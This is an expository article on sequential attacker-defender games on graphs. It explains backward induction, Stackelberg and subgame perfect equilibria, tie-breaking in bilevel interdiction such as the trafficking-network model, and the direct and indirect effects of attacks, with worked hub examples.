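# Sequential attacker-defender games on graphs in which the defender sees the attack before responding

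## The game: an attacker changes a graph, then the defender responds

A sequential attacker-defender game on a graph is a mathematical model of a conflict over a network. The attacker moves first and changes the network by cutting a link, adding one, or taking over a node. The defender sees the change and then responds, for example by rerouting traffic or switching on a spare connection. The attacker knows the defender will respond, so the best attack may differ from the one that does the most immediate damage. Engineers and computer scientists have used such games to study oil pipelines, power grids, sensor networks, and the algorithms that search social networks for groups of closely linked people.

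*A review of attacker-defender games* (Hunt and Zhuang, 2024) covers 127 journal articles from the preceding fifteen years. Much of the work on security reverses the order of play, so that the defender installs protection first and the attacker studies it before striking. Even in a network of ten nodes, the order can change both the size of the loss and the choice of target.

### Graphs, budgets, payoffs and moves

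A graph is a set of nodes with links that join pairs of them. The nodes might be sensors, pumping stations or people. Each player can make certain changes to the graph, within a budget that limits how many nodes or links they may change. In an example from *Defending Critical Infrastructure* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2006), terrorists attack an oil pipeline network with at most T squads, each of which disables one segment of pipe.

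The payoff is a number that measures how well each player did. Gutowski, Junosza-Szaniawski and colleagues (2026), in *Modelling Network Resilience*, count surviving nodes. In their game, the defender places a few controllers (devices that manage a telecommunication network) on nodes of a graph, the attacker deletes a few nodes, and a remaining node survives if it still has a path to a controller. Aziz, Gaspers and colleagues (2018), in *Defender Stackelberg Game with Inverse Geodesic Length as Utility Metric*, instead add up the inverse distances between all pairs of nodes, a measure that falls when an attack lengthens paths as well as when it breaks them. Brown and colleagues use the cost of running the system. These games are zero-sum, meaning that the attacker gains whatever the defender loses, so a single number is enough for both players. L(a, d) denotes the defender's loss when the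 attacker plays a and the defender plays d.

The leader moves first, and the follower moves after seeing the leader's move. Here the attacker leads unless stated otherwise, and for now the defender sees the whole attack. The players also know the rules and each other's payoffs. This is a dynamic game of complete and perfect information, which *Vulnerability and Defence* (2025) characterizes by sequential moves, full knowledge of earlier moves, and payoffs that both players know.

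A best response to an attack a is a defence that makes L(a, d) as small as possible. Let r(a) be the defence that follows attack a; the rule r is the defender's response function. An attacker who expects best responses then looks for

max over a of L(a, r(a)) = max over a of [ min over d of L(a, d) ].

Backward induction solves this game by starting from the last move, the defender's response. For each possible attack, the attacker works out the defender's best response and the loss that remains after it, then chooses the attack with the largest remaining loss. This is the anticipating attack. An attacker who instead chooses the attack with the largest loss before any response makes what we call the myopic attack. The game is a bilevel programme because the defender's optimisation problem is nested inside the attacker's.

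### Stackelberg and the Soviet railways

The leader-follower model comes from economics. In 1934 the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described a market in which one firm sets its output first and a rival then adjusts, so the first firm has to work out how the rival will respond before deciding.

The graph side of the subject has a military origin. *On the History of the Transportation and Maximum Flow Problems* (Schrijver, 2012) recounts how T. E. Harris and the retired general F. S. Ross wrote a secret report for the US Air Force in 1955 on how to cut the railways between the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. The Pentagon declassified it in 1999. Their model had 44 nodes and 105 links, and they found a bottleneck with a capacity of 163,000 tons, equal to the largest flow the network could carry. Harris and Ross also objected to specialists of their day treating a railway network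 as a set of separate through lines, because traffic might still get through by other routes even if all of those lines were out of action.

That objection contains the main idea of network interdiction, the problem of damaging a network whose operator will then make the best use of what is left. In *Shortest-path network interdiction* (2002), an attacker with a limited budget destroys or lengthens links to make the shortest remaining route between two points as long as possible. *A survey of network interdiction models and algorithms* (Smith and Song, 2020) traces the field from its founding work to current methods. Brown and colleagues explicitly describe these models as Stackelberg games, with the attacker as leader and the operator as follower. They add that "defender" is a misnomer here, because the operator does nothing defensive and just runs the damaged system as cheaply as it can.

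### A hub with three branches

Suppose a hub has one link to each of three branches, and no links run between the branches. Branch A has 5 nodes, B has 3 and C has 1. The attacker may cut one of the three hub links. The defender may then activate one spare link to the hub, but only A and B have spares. The loss is the number of nodes that have no path to the hub at the end.

| Hub link cut | Loss before any response | Loss with spare A active | Loss with spare B active | Loss after the best response |
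|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

We can solve the game by backward induction, taking each row of the table in turn. If the attacker cuts A, five nodes lose their connection to the hub, and the defender reconnects all five by activating the spare for A. If the attacker cuts B, three nodes lose their connection, and the defender restores them in the same way. If the attacker cuts C, the defender has no useful response, and one node stays disconnected. The immediate losses of 5, 3 and 1 therefore become final losses of 0, 0 and 1. An attacker who anticipates the response cuts C, although it causes the smallest immediate loss, while a myopic attacker cuts A and causes no final loss.

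The best attack leaves the most damage after the defender has responded, so it depends on both players' budgets. When the defender has one spare, an attacker with one cut does best to choose C, a small target. An attacker with two cuts does best to choose A and B. The defender can restore only one of them and chooses A, so the three nodes of B stay disconnected. Cutting C together with A or B leaves a loss of only 1. Brown and colleagues criticise military planners' ranked lists of assets because the best set of a given size may have no members in common with the best set that is one larger.

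The model assumes a very capable attacker who knows the spares as well as the defender does. Brown and colleagues call the corresponding assumption in their models strong but prudent. An attacker who knows less about the system or carries out the plan badly can do no more harm than the model predicts. In the example, an attacker who did not know about the spares would cut A and cause a loss of 0 instead of 1.

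### The same network with the moves in another order

Suppose the network and the budgets (one cut, one spare) stay the same, and only the players' information changes. In simultaneous play, neither player knows the other's choice, so the defender must commit to a spare without knowing which link the attacker will cut. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Information-Flow Control via Protocol Composition* that the players need not act at the same instant, as long as they choose independently.

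No fixed pair of choices is stable here. If the defender were sure to activate the spare for A, the attacker would cut B. The defender would then prefer the spare for B, and the attacker would switch to A. Both players therefore do best to randomise. If the defender activates spare A with probability q, a cut to A loses 5(1 − q) nodes on average and a cut to B loses 3q. The defender minimises the larger of these losses by making them equal, at q = 5/8, which gives an average loss of 15/8, or 1.875. If the attacker cuts A with probability p and B otherwise, the average loss is 3(1 − p) against spare A and 5p against spare B. These are equal at p = 3/8, again with a loss of 15/8. The attacker never cuts C, because that gives a certain loss of 1, which is less than 15/8. With C excluded, the formula that Alvim and colleagues give for games with two moves on each side returns the same probabilities.

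If the defender goes first and the attacker sees which spare is active, the loss is larger still. The attacker disconnects three nodes by cutting B if spare A is active, or five by cutting A if spare B is active. The defender therefore picks spare A and loses three nodes.

The loss is 1 when the attacker leads, 15/8 when the players choose independently, and 3 when the defender leads. The attacker targets C in the first case, chooses at random in the second, favouring B over A, and targets B in the third. The attacker does not target the largest branch with certainty under any of the three orders, although a simple ranking by size would select it.

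The order of these numbers follows from a general rule. *Leakage and Protocol Composition in a Game-Theoretic Perspective* (2018) states that in a zero-sum game the leader never gets more than in simultaneous play. This is because the follower can always ignore the leader's move and play the randomised strategy that would be optimal in simultaneous play. That strategy holds the leader to at most the simultaneous value, and a best response to the observed move is at least as good for the follower. The paper's own example doesn't involve graphs but shows the same pattern. A defender chooses which of two programs will process a secret bit, and an attacker tries to guess the bit. The attacker guesses correctly with probability 2/3 when moving first, 4/5 in simultaneous play and 1 when moving second.

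How much the order of moves matters depends on how strong the defender's response is. *Attack Resilient Interconnected Second Order Systems* (Pirani, Taylor and Sinopoli, 2019) studies networks such as linked power generators, in which an attacker injects a disturbing signal at one node and a defender adds a stabilising feedback loop at one node. In one case, the network is a line of three nodes. Without protection, an attack on the middle node produces a disturbance of 1.5 by the paper's measure, and an attack on either end produces 1. Protecting a node divides the disturbance from an attack there by 1 + k, where k is the strength of the feedback.

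For k up to one half, both players choose the middle node regardless of who goes first. When k is 1, the order matters. If the defender goes first, it protects the middle, the attacker chooses an end, and the cost is 1. If the attacker goes first, it attacks the middle even though the defender will protect it, because protection halves the cost of either attack, to 0.75 for the middle and 0.5 for an end. The defender gains from moving second, as before, but this time the anticipating attack and the myopic attack are the same.

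Moving first can help the defender when the game is not zero-sum. If an attack has a cost to the attacker, a defender who visibly invests in protection may deter the attacker altogether, which unseen protection cannot do. *Securing Infrastructure Facilities* (2018) identifies when this happens. In a middle range of costs, a defender who leads spends strictly more effort than in simultaneous play and deters the attacker completely. When the cost of protection is too high, the attacker attacks with certainty in both versions of the game, and the defender no longer gains from leading. In the hub example, an attack has no cost and the attacker benefits from any loss, so the defender cannot deter it.

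### Which order fits which situation

The usual argument for having the defender move first is that protection takes time to install and attackers can inspect it. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, describe two systems built on this model: one has planned police checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles airport since 2007, and the other assigns US air marshals to flights. Aziz and colleagues have the defender protect some nodes before the attacker removes others, because this order is standard in security models. Pirani and colleagues give the more cautious reason that the defender needs to plan for the worst case.

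In recent work on networks, the defender often moves first and the attacker responds. In *A Graph-Based Stackelberg Security Game for Trustworthy 6G Disaggregated Architecture* (2026), the defender publicly commits to the design of a mobile network, and the attacker then picks the most attractive path through it and decides how much effort to spend. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026), the attacker knows for certain which nodes are protected and plans a route accordingly.

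A defender who moves first need not reveal everything. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares an attacker who sees where the sensors are, one who sees only the probabilities used to place them, and one who sees neither. In the hub example, the loss is 3 if the attacker can see which spare is active, but it falls back to 15/8 if the attacker knows only that the defender activates A with probability 5/8. This agrees with a result recalled by Korzhyk and colleagues, that in finite zero-sum games committing to a randomised strategy gives the same value as simultaneous play. A defender can randomise a daily patrol in this way, but a concrete barrier stays in place, so an attacker can eventually find out where it is.

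Simultaneous play suits cases where learning about the defence is difficult or expensive. Korzhyk and colleagues mention undercover officers, and attackers who have no insider to ask.

A model should have the attacker move first when the defender makes its main decision after the damage. An oil company, for example, redirects flow once it knows which pipe is out. *Approximate Dynamic Programming for Link Reconfiguration to Reduce Malicious Input Controllability* (Mailhot, Pirani and Spinello, 2026) studies a network of sensors that track an intruder and keep adjusting their estimates towards those of their neighbours. An attacker takes over one sensor and feeds in a false signal. The defender sees which sensor was taken over and activates one extra communication link, chosen to reduce the signal's total effect on the network over a fixed period. A single round has the max-min form given above,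 with the attacker's choice of node as the outer maximisation and the defender's choice of link as the inner minimisation. Mailhot and colleagues contrast this game with earlier designs in which the defender installs feedback loops before the attacker chooses.

Data cleaning follows the same sequence. *Attacking and Securing Community Detection* (2025) concerns algorithms that divide a network into densely linked groups. The attacker acts first, using a response function like r to account for how the defender will then reinforce the detection algorithm.

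Randomising does not help the attacker in these zero-sum cases, because the defender sees which link was cut or which sensor was captured before responding. The probabilities the attacker used to choose it no longer matter. *LLM-Stackelberg Games* (2025) notes that in leader-follower games generally, the follower in practice sees the leader's move more often than the probabilities behind it.

Engineers may switch on a spare link after an attack, but if they had to decide months earlier which spare to build, that decision belongs before the attack in the model. Many real defenders make decisions both before and after an attack. To model them, Brown and colleagues add a third level, so that the defender protects some assets, the attacker strikes, and the defender operates what is left. Alderson, Brown and colleagues (2011) apply this scheme to a transportation network in *Solving Defender-Attacker-Defender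 Models for Infrastructure Defense*. *A Bayesian-network-based cybersecurity adversarial risk analysis framework with numerical examples* (2021) uses the same sequence for computer security and solves it backwards, first finding the best mitigation for every combination of protection and attack, then the attacker's choice, and finally the initial protection.

Suppose the defender in the hub example has such a first move and can make one hub link impossible to cut. A planner who forgot about the spares would protect the link to A, the largest branch, and expect to lose the three nodes of B. When the model includes the spares, protecting A doesn't help, because the attacker still cuts C and the loss is still 1. Protecting C reduces the loss to 0, since the defender can repair a cut to either remaining link.

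## What counts as an equilibrium

A table was enough to solve the hub example, partly because the game is zero-sum. But in many conflicts over networks, the attacker's gain differs from the defender's loss. For example, a thief who taps a link wants the network to keep running, and so does its owner. For such games, L(a, d) still denotes the defender's loss, and U(a, d) denotes the attacker's payoff. The two are equal in a zero-sum game.

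A strategy for the attacker is a single attack a. A strategy for the defender is a whole response function r, including its responses to attacks that never happen. A Nash equilibrium is a pair (a\*, r\*) in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone:

U(a\*, r\*(a\*)) ≥ U(a, r\*(a)) for every attack a,

L(a\*, r\*(a\*)) ≤ L(a\*, d) for every defence d.

The second condition applies to the defender's plan only at the attack a\*. The planned responses to other attacks can be anything, however bad for the defender, as long as the attacker has no reason to switch to one of those attacks.

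### A threat the defender would not carry out

Suppose a hub serves nine nodes. An attacker can take over a relay and read the traffic of three of the nodes, at a cost of 1, or leave the network alone. The defender sees the attacker's move and either keeps the hub running or shuts it down, which disconnects all nine nodes.

| Attack | Response | Defender's loss | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
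| None | Keep running | 0 | 0 |
| None | Shut down | 9 | 0 |
| Take over the relay | Keep running | 3 | 2 |
| Take over the relay | Shut down | 9 | −1 |

In one Nash equilibrium, the attacker takes over the relay and the defender keeps the hub running whatever happens. In another, the defender plans to shut the hub down after any attack, and the attacker stays away. In this second equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. The attacker would get −1 instead of 0 by attacking, and the defender loses nothing by planning a shutdown because no attack occurs.

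But the threat isn't credible. Once the attacker holds the relay, shutting down costs the defender 9 and carrying on costs 3. An attacker who thinks one step ahead will therefore attack. Subgame perfect equilibrium rules out such threats by requiring a best response after every attack:

L(a, r\*(a)) ≤ L(a, d) for every attack a and every defence d,

together with the attacker's condition above. Only the first equilibrium survives, and it is the one that backward induction finds.

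The defender could make the threat credible by installing an automatic shutdown beforehand, but then the defender moves first, which makes it a different game. Announcing the threat isn't enough. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) points out that a leader who only states a move, and would later prefer another, will back out, and that the other player will expect this. An attacker who moves first doesn't have this problem, because the link is already cut by the time the defender responds.

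Threats of this kind work only in games that aren't zero-sum. In a zero-sum game, planning a response that increases the defender's loss makes the attack more attractive. Suppose (a\*, r\*) is a Nash equilibrium with loss v. The attacker can't gain by switching attacks, so v is at least L(a, r\*(a)) for every a, which is at least the smallest loss the defender could achieve against a. Therefore v is at least the max-min value. The defender can't do better against a\*, so v is the smallest loss achievable against a\* and is at most the max-min value. Every Nash equilibrium of the zero-sum game therefore has the same loss as the subgame perfect one.

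A Stackelberg equilibrium specifies only the attack a\* that is optimal given the defender's best responses, and the defender's response to a\*, whereas a subgame perfect equilibrium also specifies the responses to all other attacks. It seems to Conitzer that most game theorists regard a Stackelberg equilibrium as the ordinary solution of a game with a different order of moves. This view raises no complications as long as the defender has only one best response to each attack.

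### When the defender has several best responses

Let B(a) be the set of defences that minimise L(a, d). If B(a) contains more than one defence, the defender doesn't care which of them to play, but the attacker might. There are two standard assumptions:

optimistic: max over a of [ max over d in B(a) of U(a, d) ],

pessimistic: max over a of [ min over d in B(a) of U(a, d) ].

*A Survey on Mixed-Integer Programming Techniques in Bilevel Optimization* (Kleinert, Labbé and colleagues) gives the same pair for a leader who minimises, and mostly uses the optimistic version. In security games, Lin and colleagues call the optimistic rule "strong". "Stackelberg equilibrium" alone may mean either, so the definition needs checking. Subgame perfection doesn't select between the two rules, since any choice from B(a) is a best response, but it does guarantee that the attacker's equilibrium payoff lies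 between the pessimistic and optimistic values.

In a zero-sum game the two values coincide, because all defences in B(a) give the same loss by definition and that loss is the attacker's payoff. Beck, Ljubić and Schmidt (2023), in *Exact methods for discrete Γ-robust interdiction problems*, therefore don't distinguish between them. In the hub example, both spares are equally useless after a cut to C, and this tie doesn't affect the attacker's payoff. Ties still have no effect on it if the attacker also has a cost that depends only on the attack, because the defender's response can't change that cost.

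Ties between the defender's best responses start to matter when the attacker cares about something the defender ignores. Suppose the defender is an operator who sends as much flow as possible from a source to a sink, and the source can supply one unit. Two separate routes lead to the sink. Each can carry the whole unit, but only one contains a marked arc (a directed link). The attacker wants the flow to use as few marked arcs as possible.

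| Attack | Maximum flow | Marked arcs in use, optimistic | Marked arcs in use, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cut | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cut the plain route | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cut the marked route | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With no cut, the operator can send everything along the plain route, everything along the marked route, or some along each. All three options achieve the maximum flow of 1, but the attacker's count is 0 in the first case and 1 in the others. An optimistic attacker therefore sees no need to cut anything, while a pessimistic attacker cuts the marked route. The tie would not matter if the attacker wanted to reduce the flow itself.

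### The critical-arc model

*A Bilevel Network Interdiction Problem* (Lopes da Silva, Sharkey and Song, 2025) studies this situation on larger networks, motivated by the disruption of human trafficking. The leader, or attacker, is an anti-trafficking agency that removes arcs within a budget. The follower, or defender, is a trafficker who then maximises flow through the remaining arcs. Flow represents the hours that victims are forced to work. Each victim has an arc to the sink, and the leader wants to minimise the number of these critical arcs that carry any flow.

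Their introductory example has four critical arcs and a maximum flow of 3. One critical arc can carry all three units, and the other three can carry one unit each. A trafficker can reach the maximum using the large arc alone, for a count of 1, or by spreading the flow over all four, for a count of 4. The leader can remove two critical arcs.

Under optimistic tie-breaking, the leader cannot reduce the count below 1, its value without intervention, and some removals increase it. Removing only the large arc forces the trafficker to use all three small ones, which raises the count to 3. Removing the large arc and one small arc raises it to 2. Under pessimistic tie-breaking, every critical arc left in place carries flow, so the leader removes any two and the count is 2.

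The two versions also need different constraints. Each critical arc has a variable z that is 1 if the arc carries flow and 0 otherwise, and the leader minimises the sum of the z's. In the optimistic version, the constraints only need to force z to be 1 on arcs with flow, because minimisation keeps it at 0 elsewhere. In the pessimistic version, the follower's choice pushes the sum up, so the constraints must also prevent z from being 1 on an empty arc. Lopes da Silva and colleagues do this by requiring a flow of at least 1/M on any arc with z = 1.

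M can equal the number of critical arcs when all capacities are whole numbers. The proof starts from a whole-number maximum flow. Each step reroutes 1/M of a unit around a cycle to activate an idle critical arc, without changing the total flow. At most M steps are needed, so the diversions never use up a full unit of capacity on any arc.

Both versions are easy to solve when a single layer of nodes lies between source and sink. With two layers, both become NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly as the network grows. In practice, the pessimistic version takes much longer to solve. On test networks of 22 nodes, the optimistic version took less than a tenth of a second on average. A general method for the pessimistic version averaged about one second with a budget of 3, two minutes with a budget of 6, and over an hour with a budget of 9, where some runs hit the two-hour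 limit.

The leader's problem is simpler when all the critical arcs lead into the sink, as the victims' arcs do. If the source can still reach an idle critical arc, some arc on the way must be full, because otherwise the total flow could increase. The trafficker can divert a little of the flow through that full arc to the idle one and keep the same total. A pessimistic leader should therefore expect every reachable critical arc to be in use, and only needs to cut off as many as possible. This is an ordinary maximum-flow interdiction problem in which each critical arc has capacity 1 and all other arcs have unlimited capacity. The same argument works when all the critical arcs leave the source, and on test networks of that kind this method took less than a tenth of a second.

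Lopes da Silva and colleagues then tested both versions on ten synthetic trafficking networks with five traffickers each. When a trafficker had enough capacity to exploit every victim fully, the two versions agreed, because the maximum flow filled every victim's arc. Halving the traffickers' capacity lowered the optimistic count even without any intervention. In one network, the optimistic count was 15 both with no budget and with a budget of 4, so doing nothing was an optimal plan. The pessimistic count didn't change with capacity. In both versions, the leader generally did best by removing the traffickers with the most victims.

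The tied flows earn the trafficker the same profit, so choosing between the two assumptions requires evidence about how traffickers behave. Counting victims is also problematic, because in the optimistic outcome fewer people work the same total number of forced hours. Lopes da Silva and colleagues acknowledge that reducing the number of victims may increase the suffering of those who remain.

Pessimistic tie-breaking is also less cautious than it sounds, because it covers only exact ties. If the marked route in the earlier example cost the operator a penny more than the plain one, and the operator counted that penny, the tie would vanish and the pessimistic count with no cut would drop from 1 to 0. A real operator, however, might hardly notice the penny. Beck and colleagues point to work that addresses this problem directly by having leaders guard against nearly optimal responses as well.

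### Randomising the attack

An attacker whose move the defender sees gains nothing by randomising, whether or not the game is zero-sum. Suppose the attacker plays each attack a with probability p(a). The defender sees a and plays r(a), so the attacker's expected payoff is the sum of p(a) U(a, r(a)). This is an average of the payoffs from the individual attacks, so it can't exceed the largest of them. The attacker might as well choose the attack with the largest payoff every time. Conitzer makes this argument for leaders in general, as do Lin and colleagues.

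The argument fails if the follower knows the probabilities but must respond before learning which move the leader drew. Conitzer illustrates this with a small abstract game. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

| Leader's move | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

In simultaneous play, Up is better for the leader whatever the follower does. The follower therefore expects Up and plays Left, so the leader gets 1. If the leader visibly commits to Down, the follower plays Right and the leader gets 2. If the leader instead commits to playing Down with probability q, the follower expects 1 − q from Left and q from Right, and so plays Right whenever q is above one half. The leader then gets 3(1 − q) + 2q = 3 − q, which is 2.49 when q = 0.51 and approaches 2.5 as q falls towards one half.

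A leader who can commit to probabilities can get at least the payoff of any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game, provided the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. The leader commits to the probabilities it uses in that equilibrium, and every move the follower might make in the equilibrium is a best response to them. A leader who can commit only to a single visible move has no such guarantee. In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) prove the more general result that the leader's equilibrium payoffs from commitment are, as a set, at least as high as those from Nash equilibria and from correlated equilibria, in which a mediator privately recommends a move to each player.

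Ties in the follower's payoffs can leave the leader's payoff undetermined, so an equilibrium may allow a set of leader payoffs. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) shows that these payoffs form an interval, which shrinks to a single value in generic games, those without coincidences among the payoffs. Conitzer's example suggests why it shrinks, since a tie at q = 0.5 does the leader little harm if a slight increase in q makes the follower strictly prefer Right.

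The conditions are hard to meet for an attack on a graph, because the defender must have learned the attacker's probabilities, perhaps from a long record of past attacks, but must act before discovering which link is currently down. A jammer that switches links faster than the defender can reroute would meet them. In the hub example, hiding the cut in this way would raise the attacker's payoff from 1 to 15/8, the value of simultaneous play. Noisy observation lies between seeing the attack exactly and knowing only its probabilities, and needs separate treatment.

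### When an equilibrium exists

If both players have finitely many moves, a subgame perfect equilibrium always exists, and neither player needs to randomise. This covers any game in which the players cut or add whole links of a finite graph. For each attack, the defender has finitely many defences, so at least one minimises the loss. The response function r selects one such defence for each attack, using any tie-breaking rule. The attacker also has finitely many attacks, so at least one maximises the payoff U(a, r(a)). Lin and colleagues prove the same for their sensor game, where the defender leads, under both optimistic and pessimistic tie-breaking. Simultaneous games may have no equilibrium unless the players randomise.

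A pessimistic leader may have no best move when moves are continuous. Suppose traffic can take a fast link with a delay of 1 millisecond or a slow link with a delay of 2. The attacker has tapped the slow link and gains 3 if the traffic uses it. The attacker can add x milliseconds to the fast link's delay, for any x from 0 to 2, but this reduces the attacker's payoff by x. The operator picks the link with the shorter delay and is indifferent at x = 1.

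If x is below 1, the traffic stays on the fast link and the attacker gets −x. If x is above 1, the traffic moves and the attacker gets 3 − x. An optimistic attacker expects the traffic to move at x = 1, so chooses x = 1 and gets 2. A pessimistic attacker expects it to stay, for a payoff of −1, so has to choose x slightly above 1. But 1.01 is better than 1.1, 1.001 is better still, and no choice is best. The attacker can get as close to 2 as desired without reaching it. This matters little in practice, since an attacker who can adjust the delay only in steps of 0.1 chooses 1.1 and gets 1.9.

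The same thing can happen when the leader's continuous choice is a probability. In an example by Lin and colleagues, the defender leads and monitors the only route to a target with probability p. The defender gets 3 for catching an intruder, −1 for missing one, and 0 if there is no attack. The intruder gets 1 for getting through, −1 for being caught, and 0 for staying away. Below p = 1/2 the intruder attacks, and the defender's expected payoff is 4p − 1, which rises towards 1 as p approaches 1/2. At p = 1/2 the intruder is indifferent and, under the pessimistic rule, stays away, so the payoff drops to 0. Because of this drop, the defender can't achieve 1, even though the set of available probabilities includes its endpoints and has no gaps.

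Under optimistic tie-breaking, an optimum exists in these games. For each of the follower's moves, the leader's probabilities that make that move a best response form a closed set (one that includes its boundary). The leader's expected payoff is linear over that set, so it reaches a maximum there. The follower has finitely many moves, so the leader can choose the largest of these maxima.

Constraints can also leave a game without a solution, depending on which player must satisfy them. In an example by Kleinert and colleagues, the follower picks the largest available number y. Without further limits, y is at least 1 whatever the leader does. If the leader must ensure that y is at most 1/2, the leader has no allowed move. If the follower must obey that limit instead, every leader's move is allowed and the follower picks 1/2. Beck and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the leader's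 constraints don't restrict the follower's response. To guarantee an optimum, they also assume that the follower always has an allowed move, that the set of allowed pairs of moves is nonempty, closed and bounded, and that any leader's variable that affects the follower's constraints takes only whole-number values within fixed bounds.

### Local equilibria in smooth games

Some attacks are matters of degree, such as how much power to put into jamming a link. If the payoffs vary smoothly with such choices, calculus can identify an equilibrium, at least locally. Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, consider a leader who chooses x1 to minimise a cost f1(x1, x2) and a follower who chooses x2 to minimise f2(x1, x2). Write D1 and D2 for the derivatives with respect to x1 and x2. The follower's response x2 = r(x1) satisfies D2 f2 = 0, and it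 is a strict local minimum if the second derivative is positive there. The leader uses the total derivative, which allows for the change in the response:

Df1 = D1 f1 + D2 f1 · dr/dx1.

A differential Stackelberg equilibrium is a pair (x1\*, x2\*), with x2\* = r(x1\*), at which the total derivative Df1 is zero and the second total derivative D²f1 is positive. (If x1 is a vector, D²f1 is a matrix and must be positive definite, so that f1 curves upwards in every direction.) A differential Nash equilibrium uses partial derivatives instead, requiring D1 f1 = 0 and D2 f2 = 0, with each player's cost curving upwards in that player's own variable.

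The difference shows up in a simple zero-sum case. An attacker divides jamming power between two links, and x measures how far the attacker shifts it towards the first. The defender shifts protection by y in the same sense. Relative to an even split by both players, let the defender's loss be

L(x, y) = x² − 4xy + y².

The attacker minimises f1 = −L and the defender minimises f2 = L. If the defender stays at y = 0, the loss is x², so the attacker gains by shifting power in either direction, and the even split (x = 0) isn't a Nash equilibrium. But a defender who sees x responds with y = 2x, where D2 f2 = 2y − 4x is zero. The loss is then x² − 8x² + 4x² = −3x², which is largest at x = 0. An attacker who anticipates this response keeps the split even, so the even split is a differential Stackelberg equilibrium.

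In simultaneous gradient descent, each player repeatedly takes a small step that reduces its own loss, treating the other's choice as fixed. Fiez and colleagues prove that in zero-sum games, any differential Nash equilibrium at which this process settles is also a differential Stackelberg equilibrium. They also show that the process can settle at Stackelberg equilibria that aren't Nash equilibria, and observed this in experiments training pairs of competing neural networks.

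The definition is local in both players' choices. It compares the leader's choice only with nearby ones, and r follows one local minimum of the follower's cost. A point can meet every condition and still not be a Stackelberg equilibrium of the full game if the defender has a much better response far away, such as abandoning both jammed links for a third. Removing or adding a whole link isn't a small change, so attacks that do this require the finite definitions.

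## Direct and indirect effects of an attack

An equilibrium identifies the attacker's best move, but it doesn't show how much the attacker would lose by leaving the defender out of the calculation. Let d0 stand for doing nothing. The myopic attack m maximises U(a, d0), and the anticipating attack a\* maximises U(a, r(a)). The cost of ignoring the response is the difference between what the two attacks earn after the defender has responded:

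U(a\*, r(a\*)) − U(m, r(m)).

This difference is never negative, because an attacker who anticipates the response can still choose m. In the hub example, it is 1 − 0 = 1 node.

### When anticipation changes the attack

Let h(a) = U(a, d0) − U(a, r(a)) be the amount that the response takes away from attack a. Another attack a beats the myopic attack exactly when

h(m) − h(a) > U(m, d0) − U(a, d0).

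The right side is how much more damage the myopic attack m does than attack a before any response, and the left side is how much more the response reduces the damage from m than from a. Anticipating the response changes the best attack if at least one attack a meets this condition. In the hub example, cutting A initially does 4 nodes more damage than cutting C. The response reduces the damage from cutting A by 5 nodes and does not reduce the damage from cutting C, so cutting C ends up doing one node more damage.

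If the defender makes the same response to every attack, r(a) is constant, and an attacker who takes that defence as given solves the same problem as one who anticipates it. If the constant response is to do nothing, the myopic attack is optimal. Otherwise the attacker still needs to know what the defence is. If the hub's operator always activated the spare for A, the three cuts would cause losses of 0, 3 and 1 nodes, and an attacker who assumed no defence would cut A, causing no loss when a loss of three nodes was possible.

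The myopic attack also stays optimal if the response reduces every payoff but keeps their order. A repair crew that reconnects half of any branch would leave losses of 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5, so the attacker would cut A with or without the crew. The line of three nodes studied by Pirani and colleagues is another example when the attacker leads, since protection halves the attacker's payoff from every attack.

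An attacker who ignores the defender's response still chooses the best target as long as the response doesn't change which target ranks first. Suppose each spare in the hub example reconnects a fraction f of its branch, so that the final losses from attacking A, B and C are 5(1 − f), 3(1 − f) and 1. C becomes a better target than B once f passes 2/3, but A remains the best until f passes 4/5. Beyond that point, an attacker who ignores the response and attacks A causes 5f − 4 less loss than by attacking C, and this difference grows from 0 to 1 as f rises to 1.

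### Splitting the change between two attacks

When the attacker switches from attack a to attack b, the payoff changes for two reasons:

U(b, r(b)) − U(a, r(a)) = [U(b, r(a)) − U(a, r(a))] + [U(b, r(b)) − U(b, r(a))].

The first bracket is the direct effect of changing the attack while the defence stays the same. The second is the indirect effect, which comes from the change in defence. If the attacker in the hub example switches from A to B, the direct effect is a gain of 3 nodes, because the spare for A does not help B. The indirect effect is a loss of 3 nodes, because the defender activates the spare for B instead.

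In a zero-sum game the indirect effect can't be positive, because r(b) is by definition the defence that minimises the loss from b. This applies an inequality from *Some envelope theorems for integer and discrete choice variables* (Sah and Zhao, 1990) to a player who minimises. Under this inequality, someone who re-optimises after a change in circumstances does at least as well as someone who keeps the old choice, and strictly better if the old choice is no longer optimal. It holds for changes of any size and for whole-number choices, so it covers cutting and adding links.

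The direct effect is therefore an upper limit on what the attacker can gain by switching, which makes some attacks easy to rule out. Suppose the attacker cuts C and the defender, who is indifferent between responses, activates the spare for A, so the loss is 1. With that spare still active, cutting A would cause a loss of 0, so the attacker can discard A without working out the defender's response to it. Cutting B would cause a loss of 3, so the attacker has to work out the defender's response to B, which reduces the loss to 0.

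How the defender breaks ties can change the split between direct and indirect effects, but not their total. For example, switching from C to A has a total effect of −1. If the defender answers a cut to C with the spare for A, the direct effect is −1 and there is no indirect effect. If the defender answers with the spare for B, the direct effect is +4 and the indirect effect is −5.

### The total derivative

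If the attack and the defence are matters of degree, such as jamming power and protection, the same split applies to small changes. Let U_a and U_d be the derivatives of the attacker's payoff with respect to the attack and the defence. A small increase in a changes the payoff at the rate U_a directly. It also moves the defence at the rate r′(a), and each unit of defence changes the payoff by U_d. By the chain rule,

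dU/da = U_a(a, r(a)) + r′(a) · U_d(a, r(a)).

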